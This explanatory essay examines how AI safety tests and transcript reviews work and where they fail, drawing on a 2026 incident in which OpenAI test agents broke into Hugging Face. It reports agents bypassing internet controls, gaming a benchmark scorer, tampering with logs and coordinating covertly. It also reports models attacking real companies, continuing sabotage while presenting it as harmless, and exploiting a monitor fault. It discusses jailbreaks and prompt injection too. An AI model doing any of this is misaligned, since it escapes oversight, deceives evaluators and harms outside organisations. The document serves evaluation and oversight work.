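In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an unreleased research model running with reduced safeguards. The agents bypassed controls meant to keep them off the internet, compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, and communicated through unauthorised channels.

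OpenAI let three outside investigators work on its premises for a total of six days. Two came from METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and one, Greenblatt, came from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings. Within four hours, the agents had developed a cheat that worked throughout ExploitGym, the benchmark they were taking. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept their cheats, and some tried to tamper with logs. About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents used a shared message board that OpenAI had not approved.

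A benchmark score alone would have shown none of this. An accepted cheat would have looked like hacking skill, and a rejected one like an ordinary failure. The scorer did not check Hugging Face's systems, so a stricter scorer would have measured the agents' skill more accurately but still would not have detected the break-in.

The records of the agents' steps also changed the explanation of their behavior. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the benchmark. The later investigation concluded that they had mainly been trying to learn how the scorer worked, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. Hiding the answers more carefully would help if the agents had wanted the answers, but would do little to stop them from studying the scorer.

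According to noze, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 agents took part in the attack. A passage quoted in an online discussion of the investigators' report describes at least one agent that recognised another agent's activity as malicious and refused to join. A benchmark score would not credit that refusal and might count it as a failed task. A judge who read one run at a time could also miss the plan, because the agents communicated through a message board and different agents held different parts of the plan. Reviewers therefore need to examine the records of communicating agents together.

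The records may be unreliable. noze reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. This and the attempts to alter logs suggest that trajectory-level evaluation needs records that agents cannot alter and preferably cannot access.

The investigation also covered only a short period. OpenAI asked the investigators to consider only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), although the version on Redwood Research's website gives a period starting on 26 June. Both periods exclude May, when the behaviour first emerged, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026). METR has called for fuller inquiries into such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the questions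 METR wants answered, including whether the agents deceived people, whether they would have done worse in other circumstances, and whether their training had rewarded the behaviour. Transcripts can help answer the first of these, but the second would require new experiments and the third would require the training records.

OpenAI had the records but did not prevent the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. In its technical report, OpenAI (2026) maintains that the guardrails in its products would have detected the incident as unsafe. If so, OpenAI could have recognised the danger but was not using those guardrails in its own tests.

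## Reading transcripts at scale, and what they leave out

Developers store far more transcripts than people can read. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million. Reading one every minute, day and night, would take a person more than 900 years. Developers therefore do most of the screening with fixed rules and language models, which make different kinds of mistakes.

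### What a rule can catch

A deterministic check is a rule that a program applies to the log, so the same log always gets the same result. A model judge reads the log against a rubric. People usually read only a sample of the logs.

Suppose an agent handles refunds for an online shop. The shop requires it to check a customer's identity before opening an account, get a manager's approval for refunds above $100, give the manager an accurate reason, and open other customers' records only when a case requires it. A customer writes that her new kettle leaked and scalded her hand, and asks for her $140 back.

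| Step | What the agent does | What a rule can decide | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens the customer's account | Violation: no identity check came first | Nothing |
| 2 | Checks her identity, which matches | The check came too late | Nothing |
| 3 | Opens two other customers' complaints about the kettle | The agent opened them | Whether the case required it |
| 4 | Asks a manager to approve the refund, writing that she changed her mind | The request came before the refund | Whether the reason is accurate |
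| 5 | Refunds $140 after the manager approves | The amount and the approval are correct | Nothing |
| 6 | Tells her she can keep using the kettle | No rule covers this | Whether the advice is dangerous |

The customer gets the right refund, so an outcome-only score would pass the run. A rule catches the first step easily, but the worst failures come at steps 4 and 6. The manager doesn't learn that the product has injured someone, and the customer may scald herself again.

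Testers can move some of this work from judges to rules by changing what the agent has to record. If the shop's software made the agent choose a reason from a list, and the customer had ticked "faulty" on her form, a program could compare the two entries. But a rule would catch step 6 only if someone had expected an agent to give advice about leaking kettles.

A sensible combination is to apply rules to every step, give the judge the questions that rules can't settle, and have people read both the flagged runs and some of the unflagged ones. Reading unflagged runs lets reviewers estimate how many violations the rules and the judge missed. If a reviewer reads 300 of 10,000 unflagged runs and finds nothing wrong, then by the rule of three, up to about 1% of them, or 100 runs, could still contain a violation.

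### GroundEval's case for rules

Flynt (2026), in *GroundEval*, argues that rules should replace model judges in evaluating agents that answer questions from company records. Such an agent can give a true answer based on a document the person asking had no right to see. It can also report that a document does not exist without having looked where it would be.

GroundEval runs the agent once, records its tool calls and drafts a "contract", which lists the records the agent must check and the ones it may not use. A person corrects the draft. From then on, a program scores each run by this formula, where v is the rate at which the agent's tool calls broke the access rules:

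Score = (wₐ · answer + wₜ · search) · (1 − v)²

The weights wₐ and wₜ depend on the type of question. For a claim that something doesn't exist, the search counts for 70%. If half the calls break a rule, the score falls to a quarter.

In one test, an agent had to find out whether a page existed. The page did exist, but the agent reported that it didn't, without ever having opened it. GroundEval scored the answer 0 and the search 0.273, for a combined score of 0.191. Two language models, Kimi K2.6 and ChatGPT-5.5, scored the same answer 0.90 and 0.85. Kimi's assessment included praise for the agent for checking all the activity on the relevant date.

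This is a good reason not to grade an agent on its own account of its work. But it is weak evidence about judges that read transcripts, because Flynt gave the two models only the question and the agent's written answer. A simple answer key would also have caught the mistake.

Another case in the paper supports rules better. The agent had to decide whether an employee in human resources could have known about a discussion stored in an archive of meeting transcripts. Her role had no access to that archive, but the agent opened transcripts from it anyway and concluded that she could have known. A judge couldn't recognise this violation without a list of who may see what, and if that list is machine-readable, a program can apply it more reliably than a judge can.

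The program needs checking too, because a deterministic program will repeat any mistake when given the same input. It recorded seven violations in that run, which should have lowered the score, but the published score of 0.230 is what the formula gives with no violations (0.6 × 0.384).

The wider evidence for GroundEval is limited. Flynt tested one model on 96 questions about an invented company. On two of the three question types, the model scored lower when it could search the company's records than when it had none. Poor searching or overly strict scoring could explain this. In an earlier benchmark by Flynt, models identified the right incident but left out fields the scoring program required, so a strict program can fail an agent over the form of its answer.

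GroundEval can also check only the tool calls that the software records. If a developer pastes a confidential document into the agent's prompt, the agent can use it without leaving a trace in the log. A contract drafted from one run will omit any rule that didn't come up in that run, unless the human reviewer notices the gap.

### How reliable model judges are

The published checks of judges that read agent transcripts are small. Zhou and colleagues, who built the SIRAJ system for testing agents, labelled 100 runs by hand, and their GPT-4.1 judge agreed with 94 of the labels. With a sample that small, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from about 87% to 98%.

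The paper doesn't divide the six disagreements into false alarms and misses, which have different consequences. If 50 of the 100 runs were safe and all six errors were false alarms, the judge would wrongly flag 12% of safe runs. At that rate, it would produce nearly 1,200 false alarms in a test of 10,000 runs with 100 real failures. If all six errors were misses instead, it would raise no false alarms but overlook about 12 of the 100 failures.

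Judges seem to agree more about verdicts than about the reasons for them. Zhang and colleagues had six models review the judgements of the adaptive testing system CART. The reviewers almost always accepted the pass/fail verdict, and they accepted 97.5% of judgements when asked whether the whole judgement was sound, including its reasoning and use of evidence. For tests of whether a model had expressed suitable uncertainty, they agreed with 98.7% of the verdicts but accepted only 89.7% of the full judgements.

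This difference may not matter to a developer who only counts failures, but it should matter to one who uses the judge's explanation to decide what to fix, because the judge can reach the correct verdict and still misidentify the problem. The reviewers may also have agreed too readily. They made their own assessment first but then saw the original judgement, which could have influenced them. They also reviewed answers from a text model, which are much shorter than a long agent run.

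The UK AI Security Institute combined model judges with human readers to test whether AI agents would secretly sabotage safety research. Its paper, *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, reports that the judge flagged some runs in which nobody had prompted the agent to misbehave. Human readers found that the judge was wrong in every one of these cases, so without them the institute could have reported sabotage that never happened.

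None of these checks measured how a judge's accuracy changes as a run grows from five steps to 500.

### False alarms over a long run

Even if a judge is equally accurate at every step, its false alarms accumulate. Suppose it reviews each step separately and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones. If its errors are independent, the chance that a faultless run of n steps gets at least one false flag is:

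P(at least one false flag) = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

| False alarms per harmless step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 39% | 87% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |

A judge that is right about 99% of harmless steps would flag 87% of 200-step runs in which every step is harmless. To flag only 5% of those runs, it could make no more than one false alarm in about 3,900 steps. People would have to check its verdicts on roughly 12,000 harmless steps and find no false alarms to confirm a rate that low.

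The problem also distorts comparisons between agents. If one agent does a job in 50 steps and a more careful one takes 100 because it checks its work, a judge that wrongly flags 1% of steps would flag 39% of the first agent's faultless runs and 63% of the second's.

Real errors are probably not independent. A judge that misunderstands one harmless habit will flag it repeatedly in the runs where it occurs and leave other runs alone, so the same number of false flags could affect far fewer runs. The table therefore probably overstates how many safe runs are flagged. A tester also can't calculate the error rate for whole runs from the error rate for single steps, and has to measure it on complete runs known to be safe.

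Having a second judge confirm each flag reduces false alarms but misses more real violations. If each judge catches 90% of violations and their errors are independent, both will catch only 81%. Asking one judge for a single verdict on the whole run keeps false alarms from accumulating across steps, but the judge then has to find one bad step among hundreds.

A fixed set of scenarios has the same problem if the runs are long. A fixed test that grades one short answer avoids it.

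### Anthropic's search of its old tests

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*). A week later, Anthropic announced that it had reviewed 141,006 runs of hacking-skill tests and found six in which Claude models had broken into real systems. The six runs made up three incidents, each affecting a different organisation.

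The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a hacker has to find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic's prompts told Claude that it had no internet access but set no limits on where it could look. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the environment connected to the internet.

In the most serious incident, the exercise's fictional target had the same name as a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company's systems, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live customer or business data. According to SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing*, the model's reasoning identified the systems as real, but it continued. In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public repository of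 Python software, where it stayed up for about an hour and was downloaded 15 times.

The earliest of these incidents took place in April, so the evidence had sat in storage for about three months. Two of the victim organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not detected the activity either, according to a column in SC Media.

Reviewers who read only a sample would almost certainly have missed all this. With six bad runs among 141,006, a random sample of 1,000 would have had about a 4% chance of including at least one. For a 95% chance, reviewers would have had to read about 55,000 runs. Finding failures this rare requires searching every record, which only software can do.

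The AI agent that Anthropic used to find the relevant transcripts also missed a set of runs with internet access. Anthropic discovered them in August while gathering transcripts for METR, the organisation that had helped investigate the OpenAI incident. In one of them, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out a fourth break-in in January. A more accurate judge would not have helped, because the first search had not found these transcripts.

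Anthropic then searched a much larger set of 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with hacking. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those, and if it had wrongly escalated just one in 1,000, people would have had 9,200 transcripts to read.

The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Finding all four is weak evidence that the search misses little. A search that overlooked half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also knew what those four looked like when it designed the search. A stronger check would be to hide a few hundred invented incidents of different kinds among the transcripts and count how many the search found.

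The transcripts also did not record that Claude had internet access. They contained Anthropic's assurance that it had none, and nothing in the prompt contradicted this. A judge who believed the assurance would have mistaken an attack on a real company for part of the exercise. The column in SC Media therefore recommends storing each run with the version of the test software, the actual network settings, the list of permitted targets, and the model's safeguards. If someone discovers a faulty setting months later, the tester can identify every run that used it.

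### When the model recognises a test

A complete transcript shows what a model did in a test, but a model that detects it is being tested may behave differently elsewhere. Researchers can measure this evaluation awareness by showing a model a mixture of tests and real conversations and asking which are which. They can also search its visible reasoning for remarks that a situation looks like a test, or make the same situation more or less realistic and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

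Asking a model whether it is being tested shows whether it can recognise a test, but it might never do so unprompted. Searching its reasoning finds only the suspicions it writes down. Changing how realistic the test is comes closest to measuring how suspicion affects behaviour, though a more realistic situation may also be harder or offer fewer chances to misbehave.

UK AISI asked models to distinguish its sabotage tests from real use. All the models it tested, including Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, could do so reliably, though the institute's summary gives no percentage. None of them sabotaged the research on its own initiative, but the institute warns that it can't rule out that they behaved well because they recognised the test.

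If a model recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, its measured failure rate will be a tenth of its rate in situations it takes for real. UK AISI used 297 scenarios. If each counts as one independent trial, finding no failures gives an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate. If the model recognised 90% of the scenarios, only about 30 would be informative, and the bound would rise to about 10%. If it recognised them all and always behaved well when it did, the result would provide no information about its behaviour in real use.

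Believing it is being tested doesn't always make a model look safer. SC Media reports that some of the Claude models in Anthropic's incidents mistook real companies for part of the simulation. A model that thinks its target is imaginary may attack more freely, so testers can't assume that models behave worse in real use than in tests.

Fixed tests are at least as exposed to this problem, especially if a model's training data included discussion of what the prompts test. Researchers can rewrite the prompts to look more natural, but then they can't directly compare the results with those of earlier models.

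### What visible reasoning leaves out

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and a judge can read it for signs of intent. This reasoning may be incomplete, because the model generates it the same way it generates answers, and the text need not include everything that influenced a decision. If developers penalise a model for reasoning that looks harmful, it may learn to leave that reasoning out and still take the harmful action. Flynt cites research showing that written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer, so GroundEval scores only actions.

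The reasoning is still useful evidence, however. UK AISI also gave models the record of a task that another model had already begun to sabotage, and checked whether they continued the sabotage. Mythos Preview actively did so in 7% of cases, compared with 3% for Claude Opus 4.6, 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none for Opus 4.7.

When Mythos Preview continued and the earlier record included reasoning about sabotage, it presented its work as harmless in 65% of cases while discussing the sabotage in its reasoning. The two older models did this in 5% to 8% of cases. A judge who saw only the output could have missed most of these runs. The institute doesn't know what causes the difference, and the situation was artificial because another model had supplied the bad intentions. The method also can't detect a model that keeps its intentions out of both its reasoning and its output.

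Incriminating reasoning is much stronger evidence than innocent-looking reasoning. Suppose a model mentions its intention in 80% of the runs in which it deliberately misbehaves, and never does so otherwise. Innocent-looking reasoning cuts the odds of deliberate misbehaviour by 80%. If the model mentions its intention in only 20% of those runs, they fall by 20%. Nobody can tell from the transcripts alone which figure is closer to the truth, because the transcripts don't identify the runs in which the model misbehaved deliberately without mentioning its intention.

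If a fixed test grades only the final answer, gaps in the model's written reasoning can't distort the score. But the score also can't show why the model refused, or whether it suspected it was being tested.

### Measuring internal states

If a model's words can mislead, researchers can try to look inside it. *N-GLARE* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measures a model's hidden states, the numbers the network computes as it processes text, instead of what the model writes.

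They use four kinds of conversation: ordinary ones, jailbreaks, plain harmful requests, and copies of the jailbreaks in which fixed refusals replace the model's replies. Just before each reply, they record the hidden states. The ordinary conversations define a normal region, and the method measures the angle at which each conversation turns away from it. At each stage, it then compares the angles for two kinds of conversation using a distance D, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The safety score combines two ratios:

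Score = ½ · D(jailbreak, ordinary) / D(plain request, ordinary) + ½ · min D(jailbreak, refusal) / max D(jailbreak, refusal)

The first ratio uses totals over the whole conversation and is high if a disguised request disturbs the model about as much as an undisguised one. The second compares the stage at which jailbreaks and refusals are least distinct with the stage at which they are most distinct. It falls if the difference collapses at some point, which the researchers interpret as the jailbreak wearing down the model's tendency to refuse.

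Lin and colleagues applied the method to more than 40 models and compared its ranking with one based on 21 red-teaming methods and over 7,000 test cases. The two rankings agreed well, though somewhat less closely as the number of models grew. They estimate that the method uses under 1% of the computation of ordinary red teaming. This estimate favors their method because it reuses existing jailbreak conversations and counts each pass through the model as a single token.

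The ranking also depends on which jailbreaks the researchers use. When they switched from one collection to another, the average Kendall correlation between the rankings was 0.54, which means about 23% of model pairs switched order.

A more basic limit is that the researchers judged the method by how well it reproduced the ranking from existing red-team scores. If those tests missed a kind of failure, the method could miss it too and still appear accurate. The method's score also ranks models without estimating how often any of them will fail. Outsiders can't use the method on most commercial models because it requires access to the hidden states. The researchers studied jailbreaks in conversation, so the results may not apply to agents that break rules while using tools.

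Internal measurements may be more useful during training. When Lin and colleagues deliberately trained models to prefer harmful answers, the internal measure changed before the models' behaviour did in about 76% of the training runs. A developer could use a drop in the measure as a cue to start a full red-teaming exercise early.

The method would not solve evaluation awareness. It measures whether a model distinguishes jailbreaks from ordinary conversation, and a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could make that distinction perfectly. The method's jailbreak conversations are also a fixed set, so they have the same weaknesses as any published list of prompts.

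## What release testing reports now and what it would add

When developers release a model, they usually publish a system card that describes what the model can do, how they tested its safety and what they found. Recent cards still report results from fixed sets of adversarial prompts, but also from adaptive attacks, long conversations and agent runs.

### How OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a model released in September 2026 and mostly compares it with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The six tests in the table differ on all five design choices.

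| Test | Source of the inputs | Fixed or adaptive | Length | What the judge grades | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenging conversations | Real use | Fixed | Saved conversations | Final response | Safe or unsafe |
| Static jailbreaks | Attacker models | Fixed | One prompt each | Whether the model refused | Pass/fail |
| Multi-turn jailbreaks | Automated attackers | Adaptive | Several turns | How far the responses would help an attacker | Graded, then pass/fail over all attempts |
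| Mental health conversations | Simulated users | Adaptive | Many turns | Every response | Share of responses that follow policy |
| Office tasks | Written scenarios | Fixed tasks | Agent runs | Harmful outcomes, by type | Pass/fail |
| Coding tasks | Employees' real work | Fixed starting points | Agent runs | The model's reasoning | Severity scale |

OpenAI acknowledges that Sol's lower score is partly a result of how the test was made, because the models that wrote the static jailbreaks had instructions to get past older GPT models. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, which helps show whether Astra can resist attackers it did not train against.

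The adaptive attackers give a fairer comparison because they respond to whichever model they face. OpenAI allows them n attempts, and the model succeeds only if none of the attempts gets unsafe help. OpenAI reports the results for different values of n, so readers can compare how well the models resist casual and persistent attackers.

Two tests in which attackers hid instructions in material that an agent reads show how much the choice of attacker matters. In OpenAI's own test, the share of attacks resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the failure rate fell about 18-fold. The security company Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks from its public competitions to estimate the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed. That chance was 27.0% for Sol and 8.5% for Astra, only about a threefold improvement.

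Counting 15 attempts instead of one explains little of the difference. If the attempts were independent, the two models' failure rates per attempt would differ by a factor of about 3.5. A more likely reason is that OpenAI's test uses GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also uses to help train its models. Gray Swan's figure is probably the better guide to unfamiliar attacks, although its test was static.

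The result for coding tasks is harder to interpret. OpenAI simulated Astra's work on more than 54,000 tasks from its own staff, and on a matched set Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. But the judge looked for misbehaviour in the model's reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to write incriminating things there. If, for example, the judge caught 80% of Sol's serious misbehaviour and only 40% of Astra's, Astra would receive half as many flags even if it misbehaved as often as Sol.

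Astra probably did improve, but the 53% figure is not a reliable measure of how much. In the office tasks, which measure what the agent did, the rate of harmful outcomes fell from 18.8% to 3.4%. The judge may also have missed much less in ordinary work, because OpenAI's evidence that Astra can hide its intentions comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes how the company uses fixed and adaptive tests to inform each other. In the adaptive tests, auditor agents change a task, watch how the model responds and then try something else. They have found models using other people's credentials and inventing records to replace lost ones without telling the user. OpenAI verifies such findings and turns them into fixed tests for later models. It plans to make this kind of auditing a main source of evidence in its safety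 arguments.

Fixed tests can also overstate failures. OpenAI found that models that often reason about how they will be graded or monitored respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests remained useful for ranking them.

### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic's release testing also goes beyond static tests. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes an automated behavioural audit, comparisons made with Anthropic's Petri tool, and testing by the UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and Andon Labs. Anthropic says in the card for the later Claude Sonnet 5 that it updated its multi-turn tests to keep up with new kinds of adversarial behaviour.

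*Automated Behavioral Audit*, a third-party summary of the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, describes an investigator model that can rewind a conversation, restart it, or write part of the target's reply. One investigation can contain dozens of conversations. The target had a real Linux desktop and coding tools in an isolated environment, whereas earlier audits had only simulated them. Some coding sessions included copies of Anthropic's code and began from real users' sessions.

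For earlier models, Anthropic used a version of its previous leading model as investigator and judge, so that no model graded itself. For Mythos Preview, it used both Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview itself. A newer model may be better at spotting what a copy of itself is doing, but it may also share that copy's blind spots.

Google DeepMind combines automated safety tests with manual red teaming by specialist teams, according to Business Standard, and reports content safety separately from advanced capabilities.

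### Anthropic's advice on building tests

In its post of 13 November 2026, Anthropic defines a safety evaluation as a measure of how likely a model is to cause or contribute to harm, and how severe that harm would be. This differs from measuring what the model can do. Anthropic also points out that "safer than its predecessor" means only that a model scored better on tests that somebody built.

Anthropic recommends that, before writing any prompts, developers state what they want to measure and bring in subject experts, such as psychologists for tests about self-harm, who can judge which situations are realistic and what a good response would be. Ryan reports that Anthropic regards a refusal to engage with someone in crisis as a failure in itself, so it also advises measuring needless refusals. It prefers a response that helps with a legitimate request while withholding dangerous details.

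Anthropic also distinguishes tests that observe how a model behaves from tests of whether a particular change caused the behaviour. System cards can leave this distinction unclear. OpenAI credits better training for much of Astra's resistance to attack, but Astra and Sol differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of one training method. Isolating it would require training the same model with and without the method, which would be expensive for a model of this size.

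Besides scoring whole simulated conversations, Anthropic recommends checking automated judges against human experts, partly because, according to Business Standard, the judges can overlook harmful information and give higher scores to long answers or to models from their own company. OpenAI corrects for length in HealthBench Professional, a graded test of medical answers, because longer answers have more chances to meet the criteria. It deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, which lowered Astra's score from 68.2 to 64.7.

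In August 2026, Anthropic introduced a test of how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. The model it tested agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, which is some reason for caution about automated judgement. But judging a research proposal is a different task from deciding whether an answer contains a bomb recipe, so the figure can't replace a check of the particular model used to judge answers.

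Finally, Anthropic asks developers to report statistical uncertainty and to record a test's settings in enough detail for others to repeat it. Small choices, such as the order of the options in a multiple-choice question, can change a result. The settings matter even to the developer. Nineteen days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI revised the model's health scores because it had configured the tests incorrectly.

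Following this advice makes testing more expensive because developers have to pay experts, grade more responses and test harmless requests alongside harmful ones. Some tests also became harder to run safely. After its own incidents, Anthropic temporarily stopped many tests that gave models internet access and added live monitoring to the web-search tests that still needed access. Isolating a model reduces the danger to outsiders but can make the test less like real use.

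### Kaur's review and reporting template

Kaur reviewed nine documents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published between 2023 and May 2025. Together, they gave exact counts of both failures and trials for only one pass/fail result on harm. None reported how strongly results for related prompts depended on one another, which readers need to know to judge how much independent evidence a test provides.

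The review is preliminary and predates the 2026 system cards. Practice has since improved in at least one respect, as OpenAI gives 95% confidence intervals for Astra's static jailbreak results. However, a confidence interval doesn't account for similarity among prompts unless the developer calculates it to do so.

Kaur proposes a template of 22 fields, which a developer would complete for each model and each kind of harm. Its main fields are:

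| Part of the template | What the developer would publish |
|---|---|
| Design | The harm, the imagined attacker, the method of attack and what counts as one trial |
| Counts | Trials, failures and answers per prompt |
| Uncertainty | An upper bound on the failure rate and an adjustment for similar prompts |
| Sensitivity | The smallest difference the test could detect, and how often the attack succeeds on unsafe and acceptable models |
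| Wider validity | How closely the prompts resemble real use, and results for reworded and unfamiliar attacks |
| Conclusion | The evidence required for a decision and the strongest claim the result supports |

The developer would also say whether the harm is probably too rare for any practical test to rule out and, if so, what other evidence it relies on. This would prevent a clean result on a few hundred prompts from being treated as evidence about a one-in-a-million failure.

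A laboratory that evaluates a model already has the counts the template asks for, but other fields need extra runs, such as success rates on reference models and results for reworded prompts. Kaur's claim that the template requires no new data is too optimistic for those fields. When nobody can measure the success rate on acceptable models, Kaur suggests publishing an upper bound.

The paper also calls on developers to register their tests and decision rules in advance. Otherwise they can see a poor result and then decide the test was less important than they had thought. Kaur wants independent bodies to keep some test prompts secret and to check whether a test can support the claim a company wants to make.

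### What governments ask for

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" to evaluate them with protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and to carry out and document adversarial testing. It doesn't explicitly require adaptive attackers or the grading of every step in an agent run. A regulator could argue that the state of the art now includes both, but how much of each is enough would still be open to dispute.

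In the United States, the main commitments are voluntary. In September 2026, six technology companies signed a pledge to monitor their models' capabilities and work with an independent auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that outside evaluators have no uniform rules and face a lopsided relationship with the companies they assess. An evaluator who wants agent transcripts or a second model for comparison may therefore have to negotiate for them.

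### What better evidence would change in a release decision

More detailed test results are useful mainly because they help a developer decide how to deploy a model, as well as whether to sell it. The developer can release the model with fewer tools, monitor it more closely or limit access to selected customers. It can also restrict use by its own staff. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI began requiring its most capable models to pass alignment tests before its staff could use them widely.

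Stored transcripts have already changed a published risk assessment. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as low, up from very low previously, though it still released the models. It attributes the change to greater uncertainty after it disclosed incidents in its hacking tests, which it had found by searching old transcripts.

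The records can also make old and new models easier to compare. OpenAI warns that scores from earlier system cards are generally not comparable with Astra's, because policies, judges and datasets change. If a developer has kept the old model's answers, a new judge can grade them under the new policy without rerunning the old model. This doesn't help when the prompts or the attacker have changed, since the old model never faced them. OpenAI later revised some of its alignment tests and had to report a second set of results for Astra.

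Failure curves would add most to tests such as OpenAI's simulated conversations about mental health, where the published score is the share of responses that follow policy. Suppose there are 1,000 conversations of ten responses each, and 2% of all responses are unsafe. Those 200 unsafe responses could occur one each in 200 conversations, or they could be every response in 20 conversations. The score is 98% in both cases, but 20% of conversations contain an unsafe response in the first case and 2% in the second.

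A curve would distinguish these cases and show whether failures tend to come late. If most failures came after the eighth response, the developer could add a safety check at that point or delay only the product meant for long conversations. Grading every response in this example would take 10,000 judgements instead of 1,000.

Step-level findings help a developer choose the right safeguard. In OpenAI's office tasks, a confirmation policy specifies when the agent should ask the user for approval. The percentages are rates of harmful outcomes.

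| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any harmful outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Leak of private data | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The policy greatly reduced Sol's unauthorised transactions but made almost no difference to Astra's data leaks. A developer who saw only the top row could conclude that Astra needed no more protection against leaks than against other failures. To choose the right protection, the developer would have to look at the steps the agent took. If the agent opened files it didn't need, narrower access would help, while if it sent the right file to the wrong person, a check on recipients would be better.

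An agent's steps also show how serious a failure was. OpenAI tested what agents do after a safety monitor blocks a command. Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs. In most of those it tried a similar command, but in 0.3% of all runs it exploited a fault in the monitor's setup. Astra did neither. Exploiting a fault is far more worrying than trying a similar command, because a better-configured monitor might not stop an agent that looks for faults.

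Agent runs are also harder to measure precisely. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that moving from a model to a whole system or several agents introduces many more sources of variation. A developer may therefore need to repeat each task many times before a difference between two models is meaningful, and each repetition gives the judge more to read.

### Testing the test on an unsafe model

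Running a test on a reference model that is known to misbehave shows whether the test would have caught a failure. OpenAI's trap test for hacking comes close to having such a reference. OpenAI took some of the hardest problems in ExploitGym, the benchmark involved in the Hugging Face incident, and hid a second target in the software around each one. An agent should never attack that target, however often it fails at the assigned problem. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the hidden target in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem in 1.3% of runs.

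Sol's result shows that the trap works on a model that cheats often, so Astra's clean result is strong evidence that Astra cheats less often than Sol did. It is much weaker evidence about rare cheating. A success rate of 1.3% requires at least 75 runs. With exactly 75 independent runs, the upper bound on Astra's attack rate would be about 4%, and a model that attacked one hundredth as often as Sol would get a clean result about two-thirds of the time. OpenAI also cautions that the absence of attacks doesn't show that Astra would respect every limit elsewhere.

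A test that catches Sol may still miss a model that recognises the trap and avoids it. To check for this, a developer could train a reference model to misbehave only when it believes that nobody is testing it. In an auditing game, one team plants a flaw like this and another tries to find it. Redwood Research argues that neither these games nor current capability tests strongly support some of the claims that companies and outside evaluators make about model safety. One difficulty is that a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that developed during ordinary training.

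A useful release rule would be to disregard a clean result from any attacker that failed to break the reference model. Suppose ten automated attackers find no failures in a new model. If nine of them broke the reference model, their results are evidence about the new one, but if only one did, the developer needs better attackers before deciding whether to release.

Kaur's template calls for a measured success rate, which takes more work than a single trial. If the true rate is 90%, measuring it to within about ten percentage points takes roughly 35 independent campaigns. On a cautious estimate, active testers in Anthropic's first bug bounty spent an average of at least 16 hours each. If each tester's work counts as one campaign, the measurement would take at least 560 hours. That would cover one kind of harm on one reference model, before anyone had tested the model awaiting release.
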